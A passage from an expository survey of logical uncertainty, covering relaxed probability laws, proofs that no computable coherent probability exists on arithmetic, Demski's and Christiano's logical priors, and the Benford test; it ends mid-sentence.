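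Condition 1 requires this directly. Weakening it to require certainty only about simple truths does not help, because the derivation needs certainty only about 1 + 1 = 2 and sentences of the form "$B$ or not $B$". Condition 2 then extends that certainty to every other theorem.

Garrabrant and colleagues apply the result to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. A coherent reasoner must give this claim a probability of one or zero, even though 10% is the sensible estimate.

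The usual example of an open conjecture in this literature was the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which starts from the sum $1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + \cdots$ and extends to complex numbers. The hypothesis is that all the function's zeros lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. Asvin G. notes that, if true, it gives the sharpest possible estimate of the error in Gauss's formula for how common prime numbers are.

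On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Alpöge found it while working with the AI system Claude. Suppose another mathematician had given the hypothesis a probability of 90% the day before. Given the axioms the proof uses, the only coherent probability was already 100%, as it had been when Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859.

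We can now score that earlier forecast. A probability of 90% loses 0.15 bits, while 50% loses one bit and 10% loses 3.3 bits. But we cannot conclude from a single result that 90% was the right level of confidence, because someone who gave 99% to every conjecture would have lost less on this one.

Confidence in the proof itself is partly empirical, because its 17 million lines of Lean are far too many to read. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof. Anyone who believes the hypothesis because of these reports is relying on observations of what computers did.

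### Attempts to relax the laws

The statistician I. J. Good recognized the problem in 1950. He relaxed the rule that equivalent claims have equal probabilities, applying it only once the reasoner has established the equivalence. A reasoner's probabilities can then change through thought alone. However, the relaxed rule doesn't determine what probability a claim should have before the reasoner finds a proof.

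In *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967), Leonard Savage considered a person who has to bet on a distant digit of π. To comply fully with the theory of personal probability, they must calculate the digit, even if that costs more than they could win. Suppose a correct guess pays $1. If all ten digits seem equally likely, a guess is worth 10 cents, so calculating the digit first is worth at most 90 cents more. Savage wanted a theory that allowed for the cost of thinking, but he did not work out which law to relax or how to justify giving each digit a probability of 10%.

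Ian Hacking proposed a "slightly more realistic" theory in the same year. It responds to the Dutch book argument, a standard defence of coherence. In this argument, a bookie offers an incoherent agent bets that the agent finds acceptable but that are certain to lose money overall. For example, an agent that gives a probability of 60% to "the 87,653rd digit is odd" will pay up to 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is odd. If the digit is even, the agent loses in every logically possible world, but only a bookie who knows the digit can be sure of this profit.

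Hacking argued that a sure loss shows irrationality only if the agent loses in every world its reasoning has not ruled out. Under this standard, the agent must consider $B$ at least as probable as $A$ only if it knows that $A$ implies $B$. The 60% is now acceptable, but so is any other probability from 0 to 1.

Daniel Garber used a related idea in 1983 to address the problem of old evidence, which Clark Glymour had raised three years earlier. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Albert Einstein showed that general relativity predicts the extra shift, and this seemed to be strong evidence for the theory. But if an agent is already certain of the evidence $E$, then $P(E)$ and $P(E \mid T)$ both equal 1, so Bayes' rule leaves the probability of the theory $T$ unchanged.

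Garber answered that physicists had learned a logical fact, that $T$ implies $E$. He relaxed omniscience about such facts by treating "$T$ implies $E$" as a separate sentence that can have any probability between zero and one. Suppose a physicist gives general relativity a probability of 20%, and thinks it equally likely that the theory implies the observed shift or some other shift. If it implied another shift, it would be false, so the whole 20% belongs to the case in which it implies the observed one. When the physicist learns that it does imply the observed shift, the theory's probability rises to 0.2 / 0.5 = 40%. This explains how old evidence can support a theory, but Garber's account does not determine the initial 50%.

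Garber's agents still know all of propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". Even this can require too much computation for a bounded agent, since a truth table for 100 basic sentences has about $10^{30}$ rows.

In 2004 Haim Gaifman limited the laws of probability to what a reasoner can manage with its resources. The reasoner considers a limited set of sentences, and its probabilities must respect only the logical connections it can work out among them. Suppose it is considering whether a 100-digit number is prime and whether it is divisible by 3. The reasoner knows that both can't be true, so their probabilities must not add up to more than one. If the number is the product of two 50-digit primes that the reasoner cannot find, it may still give "prime" a positive probability. Many probabilities meet these constraints, so the reasoner needs another reason to choose one,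 such as the fact that about one in 230 numbers of that size is prime.

Richard Pettigrew's *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (2020) extends Hacking's theory to learning. Pettigrew's example is a student who has just learned to use truth tables and is checking Peirce's law, $((p \to q) \to p) \to p$. The law is true in all four rows of its table, so a coherent student would be certain of it from the start. Pettigrew thinks the student can reasonably start unsure and become more confident with each row. Like an observation, each calculation rules out some worlds that were possible as far as the student knew, and the student rescales the probabilities of the rest.

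Suppose the student gives probability 1/2 to the law and 1/8 to each of the four possibilities in which it fails in exactly one row. As the student confirms the rows one by one, the law's probability rises to 4/7, 2/3, 4/5 and finally 1. A student who starts the law at 1% and divides the rest equally among the four possibilities is still at about 4% after three rows, then jumps to 100%. The rules for learning allow both, because they do not constrain how the student divides the initial probability.

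Pettigrew excuses only some logical ignorance. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation, and Pettigrew applies this theorem to thinking. An agent with no limits on computation or memory should therefore be logically omniscient. For other agents, ignorance is a fault when thinking would have been worth the computation and memory it required.

The standard theory treats everything an agent knows as instantly accessible. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that a simple, realistic replacement exists. Such a replacement should not depend on the details of the agent's cognitive architecture, but Schwarz suspects that some of the facts it has to explain do depend on them.

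### Requirements for a good estimate

Under the relaxed laws, a reasoner may give a distant digit of π a 10% chance of being a 7, but it may also give it 90%. To say what makes the first estimate better, researchers have proposed further requirements. Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 of them:

| Requirement | Example |
|---|---|
| Computability | A program can calculate the reasoner's current probability for any sentence. |
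| Coherence in the limit | After unlimited thought, "divisible by 6" is never more probable than "divisible by 3". |
| Approximate coherence | Before running a program, the reasoner does not give 100% to two different outputs. |
| Statistical patterns | It gives a distant digit of π about a 10% chance of being a 7. |
| Calibration | About 30% of the claims to which it gives 30% are true. |
| Non-dogmatism | It is never permanently certain of a conjecture that has no proof. |
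| Uniform non-dogmatism | It gives positive probability to all of PA's infinitely many axioms together. |
| Universal induction | With unlimited time to think, it predicts observations about as well as the universal prior. |
| Approximate Bayesianism | On learning that a large number is odd, it roughly doubles the probability that the number is prime. |
| Introspection | If it gives a conjecture 80%, it is confident that it does so. |
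| Self-trust | It expects its probability for a conjecture to be more accurate next year. |
| Approximate inexploitability | No fast betting program can win unlimited money from it without risking large losses. |
| Gaifman inductivity | As it confirms that 4, 6, 8, … are each a sum of two primes, its confidence that all larger even numbers are too approaches 100%. |
| Efficiency | Its estimate of a bridge's strength is ready before construction starts. |
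| Decision rationality | It spends its time on the bridge's weakest joint, not on digits of π. |
| Counterpossible questions | Asked what would follow if a theorem were false, it does not answer "everything". |
| Old evidence | It gives general relativity credit for Mercury's orbit on discovering that the theory predicts it. |

Coherence in the limit is a weak requirement by itself. A reasoner could assign 100% probability to both "the program outputs 0" and "the program outputs 1" until the run finishes, then correct itself. Approximate coherence rules this out by requiring the reasoner, before it knows either answer, to account for the fact that the two claims can't both be true.

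Calibration is a weak requirement. A reasoner that gives every distant digit of π a 10% chance of being a 7 will be well calibrated without calculating any of them.

Garrabrant and colleagues have doubts about requiring introspection, since a reasoner may know things without knowing that it knows them, and it is unclear how many levels of self-knowledge to demand. Gödel and later logicians showed that formal systems cannot have strong forms of self-trust, although mathematicians seem to trust their future reasoning without trouble. A deterministic program faces counterpossible questions whenever it chooses. It will produce only one output, so to compare its options it must work out what would happen if it produced another.

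### Requirements that conflict

Efficiency conflicts with several of the other requirements. Looking for patterns and checking logical connections takes time, so a reasoner that must answer quickly will sometimes give inconsistent probabilities to claims whose connection it has not noticed.

Non-dogmatism and Gaifman inductivity can conflict even when time is unlimited. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) uses a strict version of non-dogmatism, in which the reasoner's probability for any sentence the theory does not prove must stay below one in the limit. The claim that no proof in PA ends in 0 = 1 shows the conflict. The reasoner can check any particular proof, and if PA is consistent, every check succeeds, so Gaifman inductivity requires its probability for the general claim to approach one. But PA does not prove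 the claim, so strict non-dogmatism requires a reasoner that starts from PA to keep some doubt.

Both requirements have a reasonable motive. A reasoner that updates by Bayes' rule can never lose an unjustified certainty, and one that still doubts a general claim after checking every instance has failed to generalize.

Instances can also mislead. The logarithmic integral, a standard estimate of the number of primes up to $x$, is too high for every large $x$ that anyone has checked directly, but J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it is too low infinitely often. Gaifman inductivity applies only in the limit, so it does not determine how much confidence a finite number of instances should produce.

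The Riemann hypothesis illustrates the difference between checking instances and proving the general statement. On 13 November 2026, a week before Alpöge's announcement, the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) described a project that had verified the hypothesis in Lean for all zeros up to a height of $10^8$, using 240 million lines of code and more than 240,000 hours of processor time. The user admired the engineering but noted that the result had never been in doubt, so it gave mathematicians little reason to change their confidence in the full hypothesis. Alpöge's proof covers every height and is about one fourteenth as long.

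A reasoner that didn't have to be computable could have both Gaifman inductivity and full coherence. Marcus Hutter and colleagues proved in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) that some probabilities satisfy a list of requirements that includes Gaifman inductivity and a weaker form of non-dogmatism. But Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in 2013 that no program can approximate such probabilities, even if its estimates only have to converge in the limit. A bounded agent that wants its beliefs to be coherent in the limit must therefore give up Gaifman inductivity.

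## Why no computable probability respects all of arithmetic

A coherent reasoner gives probability one to every theorem of PA. When PA proves that two claims are incompatible, the reasoner also makes the probability that one or the other is true equal to the sum of their probabilities. No program can meet both conditions, however long it runs. A program can easily meet the first alone by giving every sentence probability one, or the second alone by giving every sentence probability zero.

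### A path through the sentences

If a program could approximate a coherent probability $P$ for any sentence to any desired precision, we could use it to build a computable completion of PA. PA has no computable completion, so no such program exists.

List all the sentences of arithmetic and go through them in order, accepting each sentence or its negation. Everything accepted so far must have a positive probability of being true together. There is always a way to continue, because coherent probabilities split without loss. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, makes this one of the defining conditions of coherence:

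$$P(C) = P(C \text{ and } A) + P(C \text{ and not } A)$$

Let $C$ be the conjunction of everything accepted so far and $A$ the next sentence. Since $P(C) = P(C \land A) + P(C \land \lnot A)$, at least one of the terms on the right is at least half of $P(C)$.

A program can't always determine which term is larger, since they may be equal, but it can find one that is positive. Suppose $b$ is a known positive lower bound on $P(C)$. The program approximates both terms to within $b/8$ and picks the one with the larger estimate. The larger term is at least $b/2$, so the chosen estimate is at least $b/2 - b/8 = 3b/8$, and the chosen term's true value is at least $b/4$.

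For example, suppose the list starts with these sentences:

1. Program $p$ outputs 0.
2. Program $p$ outputs 1.
3. The search through PA's proofs for a proof of 0 = 1 succeeds.

The first three choices might go as follows:

| Sentence | Largest error | Estimate with the sentence | Estimate with its negation | Choice | Probability of the path so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.60 | 0.40 | accept it | at least 0.475 |
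| 2 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.58 | accept its negation | at least 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.25 | accept it | at least 0.28 |

PA proves that a program cannot output both 0 and 1, so accepting sentence 2 after sentence 1 would give a path with probability zero. The program doesn't need to detect this contradiction, because its estimate for such a path is at most 0.05, which is too small for the path to be chosen. Sentence 3 is false if PA is consistent, but PA cannot refute it, so $P$ may give it a positive probability. The path may then include it, since the path only has to be consistent with PA.

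The complete path contains each sentence or its negation. If the path contradicted PA, some finite part of it would also contradict PA, because a proof uses only finitely many sentences. PA would refute the conjunction of that part, and coherence would give it probability zero. But every finite part has positive probability, so the path is a completion of PA. The path is also computable, because a program made every choice. Since PA has no computable completion, $P$ cannot be computable.

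This argument applies to any computer program that gives a probability to every sentence of arithmetic, including a neural network. If we follow the path using the program's probabilities, we find a violation of coherence after finitely many steps. Either the probabilities fail to split correctly, or the program gives a positive probability to something PA refutes. The proof does not show how many steps this takes, so the violation may involve only sentences nobody would ever ask about.

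Approximating the probabilities from below does not help. In a coherent assignment, $P(A)$ equals one minus $P(\text{not } A)$, so a lower bound on the probability of "not $A$" gives an upper bound on the probability of $A$. A program that raised its estimates for both sentences could therefore bound its remaining error, which would make $P$ computable. Mercier and colleagues prove that a coherent probability on arithmetic can be neither lower semicomputable nor approximated from above.

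Stronger axioms do not help either, because the argument works for any consistent theory that includes PA and whose axioms a program can recognize, such as the usual axioms of set theory. A weaker language can avoid the problem. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger showed that a program can decide every sentence about the natural numbers that uses addition but not multiplication, so it can give the true ones probability one and the false ones zero. A program can do the same for sentences with multiplication if every search has a limit, as in "some number below 1,000 is equal to the sum of its proper divisors". Mercier and colleagues reject that restriction as too severe because it excludes most of what makes the language of arithmetic useful.

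### Probabilities that collapse into truth

Mercier and colleagues also ask how far from computable a probability on arithmetic has to be. Putnam wanted a measure of confirmation to give probabilities that people can use and to have a language rich enough for science, which must include at least arithmetic. How well a system can meet both demands depends on how it treats claims about "some number" and "every number".

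A model of a theory is a structure in which all the theory's axioms are true. The ordinary natural numbers are a model of PA, but PA also has models with extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary one. In some of these models, one of the extra numbers satisfies PA's definition of a proof of 0 = 1. Haim Gaifman showed that every coherent probability corresponds to a distribution over models, where $P(A)$ is the probability that $A$ is true in a randomly chosen model. Yuan therefore interprets a coherent probability on PA as uncertainty about which model is the true natural numbers. An agent that learns that PA is consistent discards the models that contain a "proof" of 0 = 1.

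The Gaifman condition prevents the extra numbers from affecting the probabilities. It states that, for any property $\psi$,

$$P(\text{some number has } \psi) = \lim_{n \to \infty} P(\psi(0) \text{ or } \psi(1) \text{ or } \dots \text{ or } \psi(n))$$

Equivalently, the probability that every number has a property is the limit of the probabilities that the first $n$ numbers all have it.

Suppose a program runs forever, but PA cannot prove that it does. A coherent reasoner could assign 30% probability to the program halting by giving 30% of its weight to models in which the program halts after a nonstandard number of steps. For each ordinary number $n$, PA proves that the program is still running after $n$ steps, so the probability that it halts within $n$ steps is zero. The Gaifman condition therefore requires the probability that it ever halts to be zero as well.

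Mercier and colleagues prove that any coherent probability on PA that satisfies the Gaifman condition gives one to every true sentence of arithmetic and zero to every false one. The proof starts with claims that some number passes a test that a program can carry out, such as "the program halts after $n$ steps". PA proves every true claim of this kind, so each has probability one, and every false one has probability zero by the reasoning in the last paragraph.

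The next case is a claim about every number $m$, such as "for every input $m$, there is a step at which the program halts". Its probability is the limit of the probabilities that theinputs up to $m$ all satisfy the claim, as $m$ grows. The claim about each particular input already has probability one if it is true and zero if it is false. If all of them are true, any finite number of them together have probability one, so the limit is one. If one is false, say the claim about input 7, every conjunction that includes it has probability zero, so the limit is zero. Repeating this step covers sentences with any number of alternations between "for every" and "there is", and every sentence of arithmetic is equivalent to one of this form.

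Such a probability is much harder to obtain than a limit-computable one. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula in the language of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. If one did, Gödel's method would produce a sentence that is true if and only if it is not true. If arithmetic could define $P$, the formula "$P(A)$ is greater than 1/2" would pick out the true sentences, so arithmetic cannot define $P$. Arithmetic can define every limit-computable quantity, limits of limit-computable quantities, and so on for any finite number of nested limits, so $P$ is none of these.

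### Treating arithmetic as background

Gaifman and Marc Snir accepted certainty about arithmetic in their influential 1982 framework. They added empirical terms to the language of arithmetic, such as "toss $n$ lands heads", and gave the mathematical symbols their standard meaning in every model. Every truth of arithmetic then has probability one, and the agent is uncertain only about the empirical terms.

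Gaifman and Snir knew that arithmetic could not define such a probability on the whole language. But they showed that its values on simple empirical sentences, such as "toss 3 lands heads and toss 5 does not", determine all the others. They therefore counted a probability as definable if arithmetic could define those values. These values are easy to define for a fair coin, because a sentence about $k$ particular tosses depends on only $2^k$ equally likely outcomes.

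Mercier and colleagues object that this makes it pointless to include arithmetic. For example, the sentence "toss 1 lands heads or program $p$ runs forever" has probability 1 if $p$ runs forever and 1/2 if $p$ halts. The values for simple empirical sentences determine which probability is correct, but an agent cannot find it without knowing whether $p$ halts. So the definition leaves out the sentences for which a bounded agent needs help.

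They also claim that the Gaifman condition follows once every model contains exactly the objects 0, 1, 2, …. This is a natural assumption if observations form a sequence, so that "all swans are white" means that the first swan is white, the second is white, and so on. But their proof also needs countable additivity. Without it, an agent could believe that exactly one swan is black, chosen by a fair lottery over all of them. It would then give probability one to some swan being black, but probability zero to a black swan being among the first $n$, for every $n$. This gap does not affect their conclusion about arithmetic, because if the mathematical symbols have their standard meaning, the framework directly gives arithmetical truths probability one, and Tarski's theorem applies.

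### What limit-computable probabilities allow

Mercier and colleagues drop both the Gaifman condition and the standard interpretation to get probabilities that arithmetic can define. They keep only coherence relative to PA, so theorems of PA must have probability one, but other truths need not.

A limit-computable probability can meet this requirement. For example, we can build a limit-computable completion of PA by adding each sentence unless a refutation turns up, then give probability one to the sentences in it and zero to the rest. This probability is coherent but useless as a prior, because an agent that is already certain about everything cannot learn.

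Mercier and colleagues therefore mix several completions. Suppose the language also contains the claims "raven 1 is black" and "raven 2 is black". We can build three completions from different starting points:

| Starting point, in addition to PA | Weight | Weight after raven 1 turns out to be black |
|---|---|---|
| Ravens 1 and 2 are both black | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Raven 1 is black and raven 2 is not | 1/4 | 1/3 |
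| Raven 1 is not black | 1/4 | 0 |

After seeing that raven 1 is black, the agent assigns probability 2/3 to raven 2 being black, so this prior can learn from evidence. Its conditional probabilities are also limit-computable, since they are ratios of limit-computable quantities.

The example proves that coherent limit-computable priors can learn, but nobody should use it as a prior. If raven 2 also turns out to be black, only one completion is left, and the agent becomes certain of an answer to every question about ravens and arithmetic. Some of those answers may be false. Any mixture of finitely many completions has this problem, because an observation can change the mixture's probabilities only by removing completions from a finite list. The prior Abram Demski proposed in 2012 avoids this by choosing the axioms of a theory at random, which spreads the probability over infinitely many possibilities.

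Even with a better mixture, a bounded agent could not tell how close its current estimates were to the limit. Mercier and colleagues conclude that coherence itself has to be relaxed. One possibility is to allow probabilities over "impossible worlds", sets of sentences that may contradict each other. Another is to require only that an agent becomes certain of $B$ once it has learned both $A$ and that $A$ implies $B$. Neither requires the agent to know theorems it has not derived. They leave open whether a computable probability of this kind can still reflect enough logic to be useful. A program could satisfy very weak rules by ignoring the connections between sentences, but then there would be little reason to use a logical language.

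### A prior that can confirm every general law

Despite being hard to compute, the Gaifman condition is attractive because it lets an agent learn general laws. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* explains why. By the definition of conditional probability,

$$P(\text{all ravens are black} \mid \text{the first } n \text{ are}) = \frac{P(\text{all ravens are black})}{P(\text{the first } n \text{ ravens are black})}$$

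After n black ravens, the probability of the law that all ravens are black is its prior probability divided by the prior probability that the first n ravens are black. This ratio approaches one if the law's prior is positive and the denominator falls to that prior as n grows. Suppose the law's prior is 0.1, and the probability that the first 100 ravens are black but some later one is not is 0.02. After 100 black ravens, the law's probability is 0.1/0.12, or 83%. If the probability that the first 1,000 are black but some later one is not is 0.001, the law's probability after 1,000 black ravens is 0.1/0.101, or 99%.

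Suppose the agent also gives a weight of 0.05 to models in which every numbered raven is black but some unnumbered raven is white. No observation of a numbered raven can rule these models out, so the law's probability can never exceed 0.1/0.15, or 67%. The Gaifman condition requires such models to have zero weight.

Hutter and colleagues combine the Gaifman condition with a principle, which they name after the mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot, that anything possible should have a positive probability. They apply this principle to sentences that have a separating model. Roughly, a model is separating if any two functions that differ in it differ for some input that has a name in the language. For example, a model whose only white raven has no name is not separating. They prove that a probability satisfies both conditions if and only if it can confirm every general law that has a separating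 model.

They also construct such a probability. They list all the sentences that have a separating model and choose one such model for each. The model for the $i$-th sentence gets a weight of $1/(i(i+1))$, so the weights are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, … and add up to one. The probability of any sentence is the total weight of the chosen models in which it is true. Every sentence on the list has positive probability because its chosen model makes it true. The Gaifman condition holds because all the chosen models are separating.

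Like the universal prior, this mixture gives some weight to every hypothesis its language can express. The language is higher-order logic, which allows claims about properties and functions as well as individual objects, so scientists can state hypotheses in it much as they do in ordinary mathematics. An agent can also condition the mixture on background knowledge.

Including general laws in the prior matters even for an agent that only wants to predict the next observation. Hutter and colleagues compare their prior with one that treats each raven's colour as an independent coin toss. Under the coin-toss prior, the next raven has a probability of 1/2 of being black no matter how many black ravens the agent has seen, and the agent is always certain that a non-black raven exists somewhere. Hutter and colleagues found no simple rule for assigning probabilities to individual observations that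 would let the agent confirm every general law.

No program can determine in general which sentences have a separating model. If a program could construct the chosen models and determine which sentences are true in them, it could compute this prior easily. The weights after the first 99 add up to 1/100, so checking 99 models would give any probability to within 0.01. Hutter and colleagues describe an agent that uses their prior, but call it "fictitious" because many of its operations are not computable. They leave open the problem of finding good approximations. They warn that an agent that needs more precision should extend its earlier approximation rather than start again, because making different choices each time could spoil its long-run conclusions.

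Approximation cannot solve the whole problem, however. Conditioning preserves the Gaifman condition, so an agent that conditions on the axioms of PA assigns probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one. The prior therefore describes how well an agent could learn about ravens if it never made a mathematical mistake, but not the uncertainty of an agent that has yet to work out the mathematics.

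### Believing every true "for all" sentence

One way to keep some of the Gaifman condition's benefits is to apply it only to the simplest general claims. Logicians classify sentences of arithmetic by how they alternate between "for all" and "there is", before a condition that a program can check:

| Class | Form | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| $\Pi_1$ | for all $n$ | "Program $p$ never halts"; "every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes" |
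| $\Sigma_1$ | there is an $n$ | "Program $p$ halts" |
| $\Pi_2$ | for all $m$ there is an $n$ | "Program $p$ halts on every input"; "there is always a larger pair of primes that differ by 2" |
| $\Sigma_2$ | there is an $m$ such that for all $n$ | "There is an input on which program $p$ never halts" |

A program can refute a false $\Pi_1$ sentence by finding a counterexample, but no number of successful checks proves a true one. A process that assigned increasingly high probability to every true $\Pi_1$ sentence would therefore be useful. The consistency of PA is such a sentence, since it states that no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1. The process would come to assign high probability to the consistency of PA, which PA cannot prove. It would do the same for any consistent set of stronger axioms.

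MIRI's *New report* announces a theorem by Will Sawin and Demski from a July 2013 workshop. If a computable process satisfies some plausible coherence conditions and its probability for every true $\Pi_1$ sentence converges to 1, then it gives arbitrarily low probabilities in the limit to some short, true $\Pi_2$ sentences.

A sentence that refers to itself gives a short proof. Suppose the process gives each sentence an estimated probability at every stage. Gödel's method lets us write a sentence $G$ that is equivalent to the following claim:

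> For every stage $m$, there is a later stage $n$ at which the process's estimate for $G$ is below 1%.

$G$ is a $\Pi_2$ sentence, because a program can calculate the estimate at any stage. The proof assumes that if the estimate for a sentence approaches one, so does the estimate for anything that follows from it. It also assumes that if the estimate for a sentence's negation approaches one, the estimate for the sentence approaches zero.

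Suppose $G$ is false. Then after some stage, say 500, the estimate for $G$ is always at least 1%. The claim "at every stage after 500, the estimate for $G$ is at least 1%" is a true $\Pi_1$ sentence, so the process's estimate for it approaches one. This claim implies that $G$ is false, so the estimate for "not $G$" also approaches one and the estimate for $G$ approaches zero. The estimate for $G$ must therefore fall below 1% at some stage after 500, which contradicts the claim.

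So $G$ is true, and its estimate falls below 1% infinitely often. If the estimates converge, their limit is at most 1%. The same argument works with any positive number in place of 1%, so the process gives some true sentences probabilities arbitrarily close to 0.

$G$ is artificial, but more ordinary sentences cause problems too. Consider sentences of the form "program $p$ halts on every input". If such a sentence is false, there is an input on which $p$ runs forever. The probability the process assigns to this fact approaches one, so its estimate for the sentence approaches zero. Now suppose that whenever the sentence was true, the estimate eventually stayed above 1%. We could then guess "yes" whenever the estimate was above 1% and "no" otherwise, and for every program our guesses would settle on the right answer. But no program can produce such guesses, because whether a program halts on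 every input is not limit-computable. So for some program that does halt on every input, the estimate keeps returning to 1% or less.

Mistakes of this kind could matter to an agent. The claim that a piece of software will answer every request has the same form, and an agent that was nearly certain the claim was false might refuse to use reliable software. The theorem does not show how often an agent would make such mistakes about programs that people write.

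An agent can avoid the theorem by keeping some doubt about true $\Pi_1$ sentences that it cannot prove, as strict non-dogmatism requires. Hutter and colleagues' prior instead gives probability one to all the true sentences of arithmetic once the axioms are given, which is possible only because the prior is not computable.

A proposal from the same workshop relaxes coherence instead. The process would build theories only from $\Pi_1$ sentences, and the probability of a sentence would be the chance that such a theory proves it. Some $\Pi_2$ sentences would then have a low probability without their negations having a high one, so a low probability would no longer mean disbelief. The usual betting argument for coherence is weaker for these sentences because it assumes that every bet is eventually settled. For example, if a program halts on every input, checking the inputs one by one will never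 settle a bet that it does.

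## Logical priors that can be approximated, and how they learn from proofs

No program can compute a coherent probability on arithmetic, but some can produce estimates that converge to one. Abram Demski described a prior of this kind in 2012. Later researchers found that its estimates may be poor until they converge, and that a computable reasoner that updates on theorems by Bayes' rule may never settle on stable beliefs.

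### Demski's random theories

An obvious way to get a logical prior is to number all the sentences of a formal language, write their truth values as a string of 0s and 1s, and predict the string with the universal prior. But that prior takes no account of what the digits stand for, so an agent that had accepted a sentence would still give some probability to its negation. Demski, in *Logical Prior Probability*, instead generates whole theories at random:

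1. Draw a random sentence by choosing its symbols one at a time, so that shorter sentences are more likely.
2. Keep the sentence if it is consistent with those kept so far, and otherwise discard it.
3. Repeat forever.

The prior probability of a sentence is the chance that the process ever keeps it. The process can start with no sentences or with the axioms of a theory such as PA.

These probabilities are coherent. A theorem never contradicts a consistent theory, so the process eventually draws it and keeps it. If two sentences are incompatible, the process can keep at most one of them, so the probability of their disjunction is the sum of their probabilities. For any sentence, the process eventually draws the sentence, its negation or something that decides between them, so the complete list is a completion of the starting theory.

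Suppose PA cannot settle whether program $p$ halts or whether program $q$ halts, but it proves, by a long argument, that they do not both halt. Suppose also that the process draws from only four sentences, with probability 4/9 for "$p$ halts", 2/9 for "$p$ does not halt", 2/9 for "$q$ halts" and 1/9 for "$q$ does not halt". The process keeps "$p$ halts" if it draws that first. It also keeps it if it first draws "$q$ does not halt" and then draws "$p$ halts" before its negation, and the chance of that order is 2/3. The probability of "$p$ halts" is therefore 4/9 + 1/9 × 2/3 = 14/27, or about 0.52. The same calculation gives "$q$ halts" a probability of 10/27, or about 0.37.

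No program can carry out step 2 exactly, because no program can always determine whether a set of sentences is consistent. Demski's approximation puts a time limit on the search for contradictions. To estimate the probability of a sentence, the program builds a random theory until it has kept the sentence or its negation. It repeats this with longer and longer time limits, and its estimate is the fraction of theories that contain the sentence. Every contradiction has a finite proof, so longer searches miss fewer of them and the estimate converges. But there is no known bound on the remaining error, so the prior is only limit-computable.

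In the example, the program treats $p$ and $q$ as unrelated until it finds the long proof. Before that, it estimates a probability of about 2/3 for each program halting. These estimates add up to 4/3, even though at most one can halt.

Demski also acknowledges that an agent using the prior cannot become certain of a general law by seeing more and more instances. No matter how many black ravens the agent has seen, "some raven is not black" is consistent with them, so the process might still draw it. The prior in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* avoids this problem, but Sawin and Demski's theorem rules out approximating such a prior even in the limit.

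### Christiano's objection and his alternative

*Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics* (Hahn, 2013) describes another problem, which Paul Christiano found at a MIRI workshop in December 2013. Suppose the random theory already contains the sentence "exactly nine of these ten claims are true", and nothing else connects the claims. Each claim should then have a 90% probability. But Demski's process decides the claims one at a time, and is as likely to draw a claim as its negation until one claim is false, after which the rest have to be true. The first claim it reaches therefore has only a 50% probability of being true. Short claims tend to come first, so the prior treats them as the most likely exceptions to any statistical rule.

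Hahn's own example has $10^{100}$ claims, of which 90% are true. The prior assigns a probability of about 50% to any claim whose number has a short description, even if the number is otherwise arbitrary. The workshop participants considered several remedies but completed none.

The abstract MIRI published for Christiano's 2014 report, *Non-omniscience, probabilistic inference, and metamathematics*, describes a tractable algorithm that relaxes logical consistency to suit bounded reasoners. Christiano wanted probabilities that a reasoner could store and update quickly, whereas Demski's estimates approach a coherent ideal with no limit on how long that takes.

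*A tractable interpretable formulation of approximate conditioning for pairwise specified probability distributions* explains part of the method. For a limited set of sentences, the reasoner stores the probability that each sentence is true and the probability that each pair is true together. For 1,000 sentences, this takes about 500,000 numbers, while a full probability distribution over their truth values would need $2^{1000}$. The reasoner then checks that its table of probabilities forms a positive semidefinite matrix, a condition that every genuine probability distribution satisfies.

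Some impossible tables also pass this check. Suppose three claims each have probability 1/2, and each pair has probability 1/8 of both being true. Then the two claims in each pair have different truth values with probability 3/4, so on average 2.25 of the three pairs differ. But at least two of any three claims must have the same truth value, so at most two pairs can differ.

Updating is also only approximate. When the reasoner learns $A$, its new probability for $B$ may differ from $P(A \text{ and } B)/P(A)$, the value the ordinary rule gives. The post proposes a variant that restores the rule by treating truth values as continuous quantities, but this can produce probabilities outside 0 to 1. For example, three claims might each have a probability of 1/3, with exactly one almost certainly true. If the reasoner then learns that the first two are both true, the third gets a probability of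 about −1, because the variant keeps the total near 1.

### The Benford test

Convergence in the limit does not constrain what an agent believes today. In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (2015), Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues therefore require a program to give a single probability for each sentence within a time limit. These probabilities must become accurate as the program moves through a list of similar sentences.

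Garrabrant and colleagues' test case uses a sequence of numbers that soon become far too large to write down. The first two are 3³ = 27 and $3^{27}$ = 7,625,597,484,987. The third is a tower of powers, $3^{3^{3^{\cdots}}}$, containing more than seven trillion 3s, and each later number is vastly larger. They think it unlikely that anyone will ever know the first digit of the tower.

All these numbers are powers of 3, whose first digits provably follow Benford's law. A proportion $\log_{10}(1 + 1/d)$ of the powers of 3 begin with the digit $d$, so the proportion that begin with 1 is $\log_{10} 2$, or about 0.301. A program passes the Benford test if the probability it assigns to the $n$-th number beginning with 1 converges to this value as $n$ grows.

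A programmer could simply write 0.301 into the program, so Garrabrant and colleagues also defined a general version. They call a list of sentences an irreducible pattern with probability $p$ if a program can quickly recognize its members, each member is provable or refutable, and no quick program can pick out a part of the list where the proportion of true sentences is noticeably different. The proportion among the first $m$ sentences that a $k$-digit program picks out must be within

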